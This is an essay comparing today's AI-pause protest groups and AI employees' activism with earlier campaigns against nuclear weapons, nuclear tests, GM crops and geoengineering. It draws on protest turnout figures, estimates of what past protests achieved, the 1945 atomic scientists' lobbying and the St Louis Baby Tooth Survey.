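# What AI campaigners can learn from the anti-nuclear, climate and anti-GMO movements

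## Why AI campaigners study earlier movements

Since 2023 a small protest movement has pressed companies and governments to slow or stop the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, which a few companies build. Many members fear superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that would exceed human abilities in nearly all intellectual work and that people might be unable to control. Others protest over jobs, copyright or data centres' water use. No government has agreed to a halt, so the movement has little record of its own to learn from. Its organisers and critics base their arguments on earlier campaigns against nuclear weapons, nuclear power, genetically modified (GM) crops, fossil fuels and autonomous weapons.

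### The groups and their size

The Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI, a network of local groups, in 2023. It wants a global halt to frontier AI development until people know how to do it safely and under democratic control. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* describes two routes to that halt, an international treaty or a stoppage at a bottleneck in the AI chip supply. Nvidia designs nearly all the chips that developers use for training, TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines from ASML. PauseAI lobbies politicians and holds protests, and it forbids its members to break the law.

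That rule led to a split. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter wanted civil resistance (organised nonviolent action outside normal politics, such as blockades and deliberate arrest). In 2024 they founded Stop AI, which opposes building artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level AI) at all. According to *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, from the newsletter Transformer, police arrested three members who had blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices in February 2025, and that November OpenAI reportedly locked down its offices over threats from a person linked to the group. Stop AI denounced him and said it had warned the authorities. By then, Reichstadter had held a 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters, taking only vitamins and electrolytes (Morgan, 2026, *Inside the AI resistance*).

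Pull the Plug is a newer, British group. Harry Atkinson, a former story editor in film, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, set it up around the start of 2026. It wants legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how AI should develop, and it uses direct action. Pull the Plug has about 300 members and PauseAI has groups in 17 countries, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, apparently a repost of a Guardian report.

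Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, leads Stop the AI Race from San Francisco. Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026) quotes the single demand on the group's website in July, that the head of every major AI lab must publicly commit to pausing if every other major lab credibly does the same. By November the group was asking the United States and China for a treaty that bans superintelligence.

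AI protests are small, but in London they have grown. PauseAI UK's first protest, in 2023, had two people, its director Joseph Miller told Foot (2026) in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*. A few dozen came to one in the summer of 2025. A joint protest by PauseAI and Pull the Plug on 28 February 2026 drew about 300 people at its peak, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, while Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day. PauseAI UK's march to Downing Street on 21 November drew "hundreds", according to News' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026). The Russian agency TASS estimated about 1,000, in a dispatch published by Подмосковье сегодня as *«Поставьте ИИ на паузу»*.

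Turnout in San Francisco has not risen similarly. Trazzi counted nearly 200 marchers in March 2026. Financial Express put the July march at about 400, but Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* put it at just over 200. Only dozens turned out in September, according to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026), while volunteer sign-ups to PauseAI were surging after a run of AI security incidents. About 150 people stood outside OpenAI's headquarters on 14 November, according to an AFP report on the Greek site Enikos.

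PauseAI UK's review, *One year of PauseAI UK*, describes a hoped-for future in which protests double in size every seven months until a million people march in Westminster and the prime minister commits to opening negotiations for a global pause. Growing from 300 people in February 2026 to a million would take nearly twelve doublings, or until around the end of 2032. A commenter on the review compared this growth with a forecast of far more powerful AI by February 2029, when a march would draw only about 10,000 people.

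### What campaigners look for in the past

Some of the interest in earlier movements comes from campaigners' own backgrounds. One Pull the Plug cell that met in London in the autumn of 2026 included a former climate protester and a campaigner who knew the anti-nuclear movement well. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US began his career in environmental policy. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, he said the climate movement had taught him not to trust industry or let it set the narrative.

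Other campaigners want proof that they can succeed. PauseAI points to the treaties against blinding laser weapons and against CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Miller prefers the British campaign to abolish slavery, which he calls "very successful, very quickly". Abolitionists formed their committee in 1787 and Parliament ended the slave trade in 1807, but slavery itself lasted about three decades more. That timetable offers little reassurance to anyone who expects superintelligence within a few years.

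Some people who worry about AI do not want a movement. The researcher Anton Leicht has argued that a broad coalition would push misguided proposals and tie reasonable organisations to people whom officials regard as cranks. This too is a prediction about how movements behave, and earlier movements are the obvious place to test it.

### Terms

A *moratorium* is a temporary halt to developing, testing or approving a technology. A *de facto* moratorium holds in practice without a law declaring it, as when European governments stopped approving new GM crops in the late 1990s. AI campaigners use *pause* for a moratorium in which developers would stop training more powerful systems until they met agreed safety conditions, while everyone could go on using existing systems. A *freeze* is a mutual halt by rivals at their present level. American campaigners demanded one for US and Soviet nuclear weapons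 in the 1980s, and AI campaigners now use the word too, as in the October 2026 protest that KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) covered. Trazzi's demand that every lab stop if the others do is closer to a freeze than to a one-sided pause.

A *trigger event* is an accident, scandal or revelation that quickly changes how the public sees a technology. The term is broader than "warning shot", the phrase writers on AI often use, which suggests that the technology itself must first do harm. Mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep had nothing to do with GM crops, yet both helped to turn Europeans against them.

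*Salience is how much an issue matters to people when they name problems or vote, as distinct from the opinion they give when asked about it.* In a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, 72 per cent said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. That figure does not measure whether any of them would change their vote over AI regulation.

*Counterfactual influence* is the difference between what happened with a campaign and what would have happened without it. Everyone in this debate wants to know it, but nobody can observe it because the outcome without the campaign never happened.

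### Has anyone ever said no?

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, made the case against the campaigners in his book *The Coming Wave* (2023). He asks whether humanity has ever rejected a general-purpose technology, one that spreads through the whole economy and leads to further inventions, and answers that "proliferation is the default". The Ottoman Empire had no printing press until 1727, Japan's shoguns shut out the world for almost 300 years, and imperial China refused British manufactures, but all three eventually gave way. Modern treaties do little better, he says, since states routinely violate the bans on chemical weapons. Nuclear weapons are a possible exception, but they are extremely hard to build, and the world has still come close to nuclear war.

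*Efficacy of AI Activism* (Harrison, 2023), written for a summer research project, is the most direct reply. It first argues that Suleyman's examples concern the long run. A 300-year delay is a very successful moratorium, and even a short one might be enough if researchers used it to make AI safe. This seems right, but the shoguns controlled only Japan, and technology kept advancing elsewhere. Campaigners fear the same would happen if one country paused AI alone, which is why PauseAI insists on an international pause.

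Harrison's second point is about the *reference class*, the set of past cases that an analyst treats as similar enough to learn from. He argues that AI may resemble electricity as a technology but not as something to restrain. He credits the earlier general-purpose technologies to individual tinkerers such as Gutenberg and Benjamin Franklin, whereas a few very rich companies build frontier AI amid rivalry between the United States and China. (He overstates the contrast, since large firms built the power grids.) He therefore selects cases by what drives a technology and what motivates restraint. For the first, he asks who develops the technology and what intellectual, strategic, commercial and public value it has. For the second, he asks whether people fear present or future harm, whether they fear catastrophe, whether a warning shot has occurred, and how much the public would lose by going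 without the technology.

Six technologies passed, each with a protest movement attached. For each, Harrison estimated counterfactual influence, which he defines as

P(outcome with protests) − P(outcome without protests).

If Europe had a 40 per cent chance of halting GM approvals without protests and an 80 per cent chance with them, the protests' influence would be 40 percentage points. Harrison's ranges are as follows.

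| Outcome | Influence of protest, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Specific UK emissions policies, 2019 | 40–70 |
| Cancellation of SCoPEx, a solar geoengineering experiment | 30–60 |
| Europe's de facto moratorium on GM crops, late 1990s | 30–50 |
| Reagan's move towards a nuclear freeze, 1980s | 20–40 |
| Cancellation of SPICE, another geoengineering experiment | 10–30 |
| Germany's nuclear phase-out, 2011 to 2023 | 10–30 |
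| National bans on CFCs, late 1970s | 5–25 |
| Nuclear arms treaties after Reagan's shift | 5–15 |
| Kazakhstan's surrender of its nuclear weapons, 1990s | 5–15 |
| Sweden's abandonment of its nuclear weapons programme, 1960s | 1–15 |
| Stricter international rules on CFCs from 1990 | 1–10 |

Harrison describes these estimates as guesses made after two to five hours of reading per case, and he discloses that he has taken part in AI protests. He first calculated protest's effect by subtracting the no-protest probability from 100 per cent, as if protest had made each outcome certain. He changed the definition after a commenter, Jobst Heitzig, pointed out that this overstated the effect. The corrected figure still doesn't show how likely the outcome was without protest. A ten-point effect could mean a rise from 5 to 15 per cent, which triples the chance, or from 85 to 95 per cent, where the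 outcome was already very likely.

Harrison gives his highest figures to decisions that a single government, university or group of neighbouring governments could take alone, and low figures to international agreements. PauseAI wants an international agreement, and the CFC treaty, which it holds up as a model, is at the bottom of the table.

### Weaknesses of the method

Harrison looked for cases in which protest "might have been influential". He set aside the Boeing 2707, a supersonic airliner that lost its US government funding in 1971, because technical trouble and rising costs may have mattered more than the 30 or so groups that lobbied against it. His list also leaves out campaigns that failed, which especially undermines lessons about tactics. Harrison notes that broad coalitions fought both GM crops and SCoPEx, and infers, with some support from other research, that diverse movements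 do better. But successful cases alone can't show this, because the movements that failed may have been just as diverse. One commenter raised a bias in the other direction. Once a protest succeeds, the technology looks as if it had been doomed all along, and historians forget that anyone had to stop it.

There are also very few cases. Harrison's framework compares six technologies on nine features, which is too few technologies to tell which of several possible explanations accounts for a success. Political circumstances differ too. Kazakhstan was leaving a collapsing Soviet Union, and another commenter observed that a protest that moves a responsive democracy like Sweden might achieve nothing in Iran.

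It is also hard to separate the effect of protest from other causes, as the two geoengineering experiments show. SCoPEx was a Harvard project to study cooling the Earth by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. Its researchers planned a test run without particles in northern Sweden. The Indigenous Saami Council and Swedish environmental groups demanded its cancellation, and about a month later the Harvard advisory committee put the test on hold. Harrison infers from the timing that the protest caused the delay, which is reasonable but not conclusive. The timing is misleading in the case of SPICE, a British project. Its organisers postponed their experiment on 26 September 2011, and the campaigners' open letter came out later the same day. Fear of such opposition played some part in the postponement. But several SPICE engineers had also applied for a patent on a stratospheric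 balloon, and the project's lead scientist cited that conflict of interest when he cancelled the experiment in 2012.

Campaigners' influence on larger decisions is even harder to determine. In Kazakhstan, a movement led by the poet Olzhas Suleimenov forced the Soviet authorities to cancel 11 of the 18 nuclear tests scheduled for 1989, and the test site closed two years later. It is far less clear how much the protesters contributed to Kazakhstan giving up its nuclear weapons, which it did by 1995 with American money and technical help. Environmental groups publicised the danger of CFCs from 1974 and helped to bring about the first American bans. But by the mid-1980s the chemical maker DuPont had also realised that global rules would create a profitable market for its substitutes, and it supported the treaty restricting CFCs. There is no comparable substitute for frontier AI ready to be sold.

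### The danger of wrong lessons

Mikhail Samin, replying to Harrison, thought it "too easy to learn wrong lessons" from GM crops and nuclear power, and feared that campaigners who did so could do substantial net harm. He argued that none of the earlier movements faced companies ready to spend perhaps tens of billions of dollars on lobbying, or a technology that policymakers saw as uniquely important to national competitiveness. In his view, policymakers see AI as something like railroads, and it would take a clear scientific consensus on the danger for them to see it as something like CFCs. He also thought that politicians who act only to appease a frightened public may restrict useful technology and miss the dangerous kind.

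Harrison answered that Samin was confusing what companies could spend with what they actually spend. The earlier stakes were also large. A 2010 German law that extended the lives of nuclear plants was worth around €73 billion in extra profit to energy companies. Harrison's reply was fair when he wrote it in February 2024, but it is much weaker now. Leading the Future, a single network of pro-AI political funds, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million, while Harrison's figure for American biotech lobbying from 1998 to 2003 is just over $140 million in total.

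A different commenter pointed out that nuclear weapons, fossil fuels, CFCs and GM crops were all in use before anyone restrained them, and that waiting that long with AGI might be too late. Geoengineering is a closer match in this respect, though universities ran the experiments and had little money at stake. Harrison thought GM crops were the best match overall, because they had strong commercial backing and no disaster had occurred. Even so, he was not very hopeful about a pause. Few politicians supported one when he wrote, and he expected protest to do more to raise public awareness of AI than to halt its development.

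## The atomic scientists who organised after 1945

The first people to campaign against nuclear weapons had helped to build them. In the autumn of 1945 scientists from the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that made the atomic bomb, began lobbying in Washington. Within a year they had won a dispute with the US Army over who would run atomic energy. They failed to get what many of them cared about most, an international agreement to prevent a nuclear arms race.

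### Second thoughts in Chicago

Dissent began at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, whose main task was to prove that a nuclear chain reaction and plutonium production would work. The laboratory finished this task early and the project's focus moved to other sites, which gave the Chicago staff more time and distance for second thoughts, as Arms Control Wonk's *The Franck Report* (2011) points out. They also lost their original reason for building the bomb, the fear that Germany would get one first, when Germany surrendered in May 1945.

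On 11 June a committee of seven under James Franck, a Nobel laureate who had left Germany in 1933, completed a secret report for the government. Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report*, argued that the United States could not stay ahead for long. Foreign physicists already knew the basic science, and the Soviet Union almost certainly had uranium somewhere in its territory. A larger stockpile would not protect a country whose industry was packed into a few cities. Rivals might need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight or ten to draw level. (The first Soviet test came in August 1949, about four years later.)

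The committee concluded that only an international agreement could prevent an arms race, and that bombing Japan without warning would destroy the trust such an agreement needed. It proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island instead. It argued that early use against Japan would be a mistake even if a race was inevitable, because the first explosion would start the race, and the United States could use a delay in revealing the bomb to extend its lead.

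The committee suggested two forms of international control. One was to ration uranium ore so that no country had enough to make bombs, though this would also rule out nuclear power. The other was to let countries mine as much as they liked while inspectors accounted for every pound. PauseAI's idea of halting AI through the chip supply resembles the rationing scheme and has a similar drawback, since the same chips have many harmless uses.

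The committee that advised President Harry Truman on the bomb reconsidered its use on 21 June and again saw no alternative. In July the physicist Leo Szilard gathered about 70 signatures on a petition to Truman. It opposed atomic attacks on Japan unless the United States had first published its peace terms and Japan had refused to surrender. The petition did not reach Truman before the bombs fell. Manhattan Project officials later blacked out sentences in every copy of the Franck Report.

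### Beating the May-Johnson bill

On 3 October 1945 Truman urged Congress to pass the May-Johnson bill, which the War Department had helped to draft. It would have given a commission of soldiers and civilians sweeping powers over atomic energy. Breaches of secrecy could have meant ten years in prison. According to Garisto's *December 1945* (2021), the scientists had three main arguments against the bill: civilians should be in charge, secrecy would damage science, and the world needed international control.

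Representative Andrew May allowed one day of hearings, on 9 October, and gave it to supporters of the bill, including General Leslie Groves, the Manhattan Project's military head. Szilard and two colleagues, Harold Urey and Edward Condon, called this a "shocking abuse of legislative discretion", according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. They went to Washington to demand more hearings, and May added a second day on 18 October, when Szilard testified.

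The scientists did not all agree about the bill. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, found it acceptable, as did Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The argument was fiercest at Los Alamos, where many were loyal to Oppenheimer. Even so, by the end of October all four main sites had agreed to send people to Washington to meet senators three times a week. In November they founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which soon became the Federation of American Scientists and is still known as FAS. It had a small office and one secretary. The League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a union federation, backed its campaign for civilian control.

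The delay gave other opponents time to act. The bill stalled in the Senate, and John Snyder, a senior Truman aide, wrote a critical analysis of it. Truman dropped his support before the end of November. Senator Brien McMahon became chairman of a new committee on atomic energy, appointed Condon as its adviser and had scientists teach its members some physics. On 20 December he introduced a replacement bill.

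Groves then attacked McMahon's bill for its weak security and for leaving bombs in civilian custody. A spying case that broke in February 1946 helped him. The Senate tightened the secrecy rules and added a military liaison committee, then passed the bill on 1 June. The House passed it on 20 July by 265 votes to 79, according to the encyclopedia article *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Truman signed it on 1 August, and the civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over on 1 January 1947.

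The scientists won civilian control but did much less well on secrecy. McMahon had promised in his first draft to spread scientific information, but the final Act stopped the United States from sharing nuclear technology even with Britain, its wartime partner, and required FBI investigations of scientists who wanted access to restricted data. The National WWII Museum credits the scientists with relaxing the restrictions on sharing knowledge, which seems to overstate what they achieved.

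The scientists probably made a large difference to the outcome, though they had help. May's haste offended people who had no quarrel with the Army, and Snyder objected from inside the administration. The scientists' request was also fairly easy to grant. Congress was choosing who would run a weapons programme that would continue either way, and the Act let the president order the commission to give the armed forces bombs whenever he thought it necessary.

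### International control and the loyalty investigations

International control had its best chance in 1946. That March, a group under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, the head of a public power company, published a plan that was largely Oppenheimer's work. An international authority would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant capable of making bomb material. A country with such a plant of its own would be breaking the rules, so inspectors would not have to prove that it was misusing the plant.

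Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American proposal to the United Nations in June, added punishments that no country could veto. Under his plan the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first, would not give up its veto, and was already developing its own bomb. By the end of the year the talks were deadlocked, and the scientists, who could lobby American senators in person, had no way to lobby Stalin.

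The Cold War soon made the scientists suspects at home. FAS had nearly 2,500 members by 1948, according to its *Our History*. That March the House Un-American Activities Committee called Condon, who had advised McMahon, one of the weakest links in American atomic security. The committee never proved he was disloyal, but its accusations showed other scientists that political work could make them targets, and many kept quiet. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body the scientists had fought for, revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance.

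The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* survived these years. Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted the Franck Report, co-founded the magazine in Chicago in December 1945 and published a censored version of the report the following May. Since 1947 its cover and later its website have carried the Doomsday Clock, on which midnight stands for catastrophe.

### Private talks and public advocacy

In 1955 Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell called on scientists from both Cold War blocs to meet and discuss the nuclear danger. The first meeting took place in 1957 in Pugwash, a Canadian village that gave its name to a lasting series of conferences. Participants speak for themselves and talk in private, so they can try out ideas that their governments are not ready to propose. Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who ran Pugwash for many years, had left the Manhattan Project in late 1944 after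 learning that Germany had no serious bomb programme. He is the only scientist known to have left it for reasons of conscience. Pugwash's influence is hard to measure, both because its most useful conversations were confidential and because many participants could reach officials without it.

Staff and students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology founded the Union of Concerned Scientists in 1969. It publishes technical criticism of weapons and energy policy, lobbies Congress and recruits supporters who are not scientists. A decade before its founding, thousands of scientists had signed the chemist Linus Pauling's public petition against nuclear tests. Unlike a petition, a permanent organisation could follow an issue through years of hearings and budgets.

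### Seismic stations at the test sites

In 1986 American and Soviet scientists used private contacts to stage a public demonstration about verification, an old obstacle to a complete ban on nuclear tests. The 1963 test-ban treaty had left underground tests legal, partly because American opponents of a full ban said the Soviets could hide them. These opponents claimed that exploding a bomb in a huge, deep cavern could weaken its seismic signal by a factor of 300, making a 30-kiloton bomb look roughly like a 100-ton one. The Soviets distrusted the many on-site inspections that Washington wanted.

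*How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) gives a participants' account of the effort to monitor nuclear tests jointly. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev halted Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985, but President Ronald Reagan declined to join him. At a workshop in Moscow the following May, Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, proposed joint seismic stations around both countries' test sites. Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist close to Gorbachev, sought government approval over the weekend and signed. On 9 July American seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan and began setting up three stations around the Semipalatinsk test site. Soviet seismologists went to Nevada two years later.

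The Soviet moratorium lasted through 1986, so at first the stations had no Soviet bomb tests to detect. The team measured the ground's background noise and placed the permanent instruments in boreholes 100 metres deep to escape surface noise. It also used chemical explosions to measure how well the rock under the test sites carried seismic waves.

The seismometers recorded higher frequencies than earthquake researchers normally use, because explosions stand out better at those frequencies. In a Norwegian recording from 1979, waves from a distant earthquake dominate between 1.2 and 3.2 hertz, but a Soviet test of only half a kiloton appears as a sharp spike between 3.2 and 5.2 hertz.

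This work weakened the argument that tests could be hidden, because it helped show how small an explosion nearby stations could detect, although it did not try hiding an explosion in a cavern. It more directly countered the belief that Moscow would never let foreigners monitor its test sites, because Americans were now there with their instruments.

In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop American tests above one kiloton for as long as the Soviet Union did the same. Von Hippel and colleagues say that Soviet openness had a "dramatic impact" on the House. But it took six more years to find enough votes in the Senate, and the Soviet Union had dissolved by the time a moratorium became law in October 1992. The law also required negotiations on a full ban, which produced the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. The treaty has never entered into force, though von Hippel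 and colleagues say that every nuclear-armed country except North Korea has observed it since 1998.

They are judging their own work, and they had the help of a Soviet leader who wanted it to succeed. They acknowledge that today's governments in Beijing, Moscow and Washington have not welcomed ideas from independent scientists. Still, the project is a useful model for AI. The seismologists showed that a treaty could be verified before one was agreed, and rivals in AI would also need a way to check that a pause was real.

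### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then advance faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for setting the pace of development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

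The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. A copy of the list made on the first day (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) has 1,134 entries, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Nearly a quarter were anonymous. The total soon reached 1,224.

Some signatories compared AI with the bomb. Leo Gao of OpenAI, for example, likened AI that builds better AI to a runaway chain reaction. But the signatories disagreed about what to do. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, thought an indefinite ban on AI development might become necessary, while his colleague Dylan Moore wanted the United States to keep its lead. Danny Sawyer of Google feared that slowing AI could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than one improvised in a crisis. The blogger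 Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, praises the wording for letting people with such different views sign. But because the wording allows this, nobody knows how many signatories would support any particular restriction.

The atomic scientists had an easier target in this respect, because they could object to specific clauses in one bill and then support a better one. AI researchers could do the same. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, criticises a draft federal law that he says Anthropic has been circulating privately. Under the draft, the government could halt the training of a model only by proving an imminent risk of catastrophe to a single court in Washington, and each order would expire after 45 days. If his description is correct, the draft is in tension with the company's support for being able to slow AI down.

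That support was public and quick. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the letter, while Meta declined to comment, according to Gold (2026) in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped to shape the wording. Groves, by contrast, opposed the scientists' bill in Congress. The companies' backing gets their employees a hearing in Washington, but it also obscures how far the letter reflects the employees' own judgement. The companies gave up little by supporting the letter, since it required no one to slow down.

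Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind, opposed a contract with the Pentagon that he thought lacked binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. More than 250 employees signed his petition, and he sent managers a 25-page alternative, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026). Google signed the contract anyway, and Turner resigned.

### Resignations and shares

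The best-known resignation came on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Coxon, who had signed "Pacing the Frontier" six weeks earlier, said he was leaving the industry (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the study of how to make AI do what people intend), replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent and said the company had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe.

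Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within two days. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but feared what the pressure to race would lead to. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, describe a surge of public attention to AI risk in the days after the post. Some of it was due to company chiefs calling for a slowdown at the same time.

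Not everyone who resigned from an AI company earlier left the industry. Jan Leike quit OpenAI in 2024, saying that safety had taken second place to products, and in 2026 he signed "Pacing the Frontier" as an Anthropic employee. Coxon's exit from the industry is closer to Rotblat's from the Manhattan Project, but Rotblat left because the rival he feared had given up its bomb project. AI researchers who stay usually point to rivals that are still racing, and a resignation does not slow those rivals.

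Most of the atomic scientists organised after their wartime work was done. Many were still at the laboratories in October 1945 and bound by secrecy, but they had already built the bomb and had university jobs to go to. AI researchers who organise now risk their current work and income. Some have also faced legal limits on what they may say. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from warning the public, The Hill reported.

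The atomic scientists also owned no shares in the bomb. Many AI researchers have a stake in the companies they warn about, so critics can dismiss their talk of dangerously powerful AI as advertising. Coxon anticipated this charge. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value, though he still owned OpenAI shares. On 19 November, the day Anthropic floated on the stock market, Zvi noted in *AI #195* that Coxon had pledged to donate his equity. Shares can also keep a worried employee silent, and a flotation raises the amounts at stake.

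AI researchers have a power that the atomic scientists lacked in 1945, when refusing to work could no longer prevent the bomb. Companies still need skilled people to build their next models, and Wiblin argues that internal criticism has worked partly because companies fear losing staff. This power may not last. Anthropic said in June that its AI, Claude, was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's code. If AI research becomes largely automatic, as the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" think it soon could, a threat to resign will matter much less.

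## The campaign against nuclear weapons tests, 1954 to 1963

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The test, Castle Bravo, was almost three times as powerful as its designers had expected, according to The Appendix's *Atomic Anxiety and the Tooth Fairy* (2014). Its fallout, radioactive debris that drops to earth after a nuclear explosion, poisoned Marshall Islanders and reached a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, about 85 miles away. The crew fell ill, and one of them died that September.

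Fallout also reached the American mainland, where radioactive rain fell on Chicago in 1955. Nobody there could see or taste the fallout, or point to a neighbour it had made ill. Yet it became a national grievance, and in 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the air, under water and in space.

### Strontium in the milk

A large nuclear explosion throws debris into the stratosphere, and rain and snow gradually bring it down. The debris includes radioactive strontium-90, which living things absorb much as they do calcium. Grass takes both from the soil, cows eat the grass and pass both into their milk, and children who drink the milk build both into their bones and teeth. There the strontium-90 gives off radiation close to the bone marrow, where scientists feared it would cause leukaemia and bone cancer. It has a half-life of about 28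 years, though the body slowly replaces some of it. About half the strontium-90 in people's diet came from milk, according to *Baby Tooth Survey*, a booklet for the public from the Committee for Nuclear Information.

The US Public Health Service tested milk from five cities and reported in 1958 that St Louis had the most strontium-90. It said that a person who drank such milk for a lifetime would receive only about a quarter of the safe exposure. The idea of a safe exposure assumed a threshold below which radiation did no harm, and many physicists thought the evidence for one was weak. If risk instead rises in proportion to dose, even a tiny dose could kill many people when it reaches a whole population. Most experts now accept this proportional model, but in 1958 the question was open, and parents reading the figures could not settle it.

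### Pauling's petition, SANE and Women Strike for Peace

Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate, made testing an issue in the 1956 presidential election, which he lost. The following year Linus Pauling spoke at Washington University in St Louis and worked with two professors there, the biologist Barry Commoner and the physicist Edward Condon, to draft his petition against tests. By January 1958, when Pauling took the petition to the United Nations, 9,235 scientists had signed.

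The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), which the magazine editor Norman Cousins helped to found in 1957, tried to reach a wider public. That November it ran a newspaper advertisement in which 48 prominent Americans called on every country to suspend nuclear tests at once. The historian Lawrence Wittner notes in *Looking Back* that the advertisement presented an end to testing as both a remedy for contamination and a first step towards controlling nuclear weapons.

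*From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) describes a later advertisement that showed Benjamin Spock, the famous baby doctor, frowning at a small girl above the words "Dr. Spock Is Worried." SANE also tried to look like more than a left-wing group. The speakers at its May 1960 rally in Madison Square Garden ranged from Alfred Landon, a former Republican presidential candidate, to the socialist Norman Thomas. Five thousand people then marched with Thomas to the United Nations.

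Women Strike for Peace began on 1 November 1961, soon after the nuclear powers resumed testing. Women in dozens of American cities left their homes and jobs for a day to protest. Many spoke as mothers worried about fallout in their children's milk, which made it harder to dismiss them as radicals.

### Collecting the teeth

A month after drafting the petition, Commoner told Pauling that he wanted to give people in St Louis the facts about fallout so they could make up their own minds about policy. He and others founded the Greater St Louis Citizens' Committee for Nuclear Information in the spring of 1958. Its 185 founding members included 93 women and 36 doctors, according to the Missouri Encyclopedia. Many members opposed testing, but the committee never took an official position on it, as Becker Medical Library's *St. Louis Baby Tooth Survey, 1959-1970* notes.

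That August the biochemist Herman Kalckar proposed in the journal *Nature* that scientists measure radioactivity in baby teeth. Researchers had been relying on bones from autopsies, which were scarce and came mainly from adults. Bone also renews itself throughout life, but the crown of a tooth keeps the strontium it had when it formed. Children lose their front teeth at about seven, so a tooth that fell out in 1958 contained strontium from around 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb. Families were throwing away these teeth, which were the only baseline for measuring fallout from the later tests.

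The committee started the Baby Tooth Survey in December 1958 under Louise Reiss, a physician at the city health department. She aimed to collect 50,000 teeth a year. Volunteers, most of them women, distributed forms through schools, libraries and drugstores. Children's television programmes promoted the survey, and the mayor proclaimed a Tooth Survey Week. Every child who sent a tooth got a button reading "I Gave My Tooth to Science". The survey collected almost 15,000 teeth in its first year and 10,000 in one month of 1960. It had about 300,000 by the time it closed around 1970, though published totals range from 250,000 to 320,000.

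Volunteers put each tooth in a numbered envelope and clipped it to a card with the child's details. A dentist recorded the state of the root and any cavities or fillings. The staff then sorted the teeth by year and combined some into batches, because a laboratory needed far more material than one tooth could provide. A commercial laboratory in New Jersey made the early measurements. Washington University opened its own laboratory in 1961, funded by a $197,454 grant from the Public Health Service, which had called the milk safe. Steel from a First World War battleship shielded the laboratory's Geiger counter, because steel made before 1945 contains no fallout that could disturb the reading.

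### The results, and the question of illness

Reiss published the first results in *Science* in November 1961. Teeth and bone took up strontium-90 at the same rate, so researchers could use teeth to estimate levels in bone. Children born in 1954 had far more strontium-90 in their front teeth than children born in 1951. Whether they had drunk breast milk or cow's milk made no appreciable difference.

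Harold Rosenthal, a biochemist at the university's dental school, went on measuring for another decade. Rosenthal, in *Implications of Environmental Strontium 90 Accumulation in Teeth and Bone of Children*, relates teeth to milk by a simple equation,

C_T = K × C_D,

in which C_T is the strontium-90 per gram of calcium in the tooth's crown, C_D is the same quantity in cow's milk, and K is a constant for each kind of tooth.

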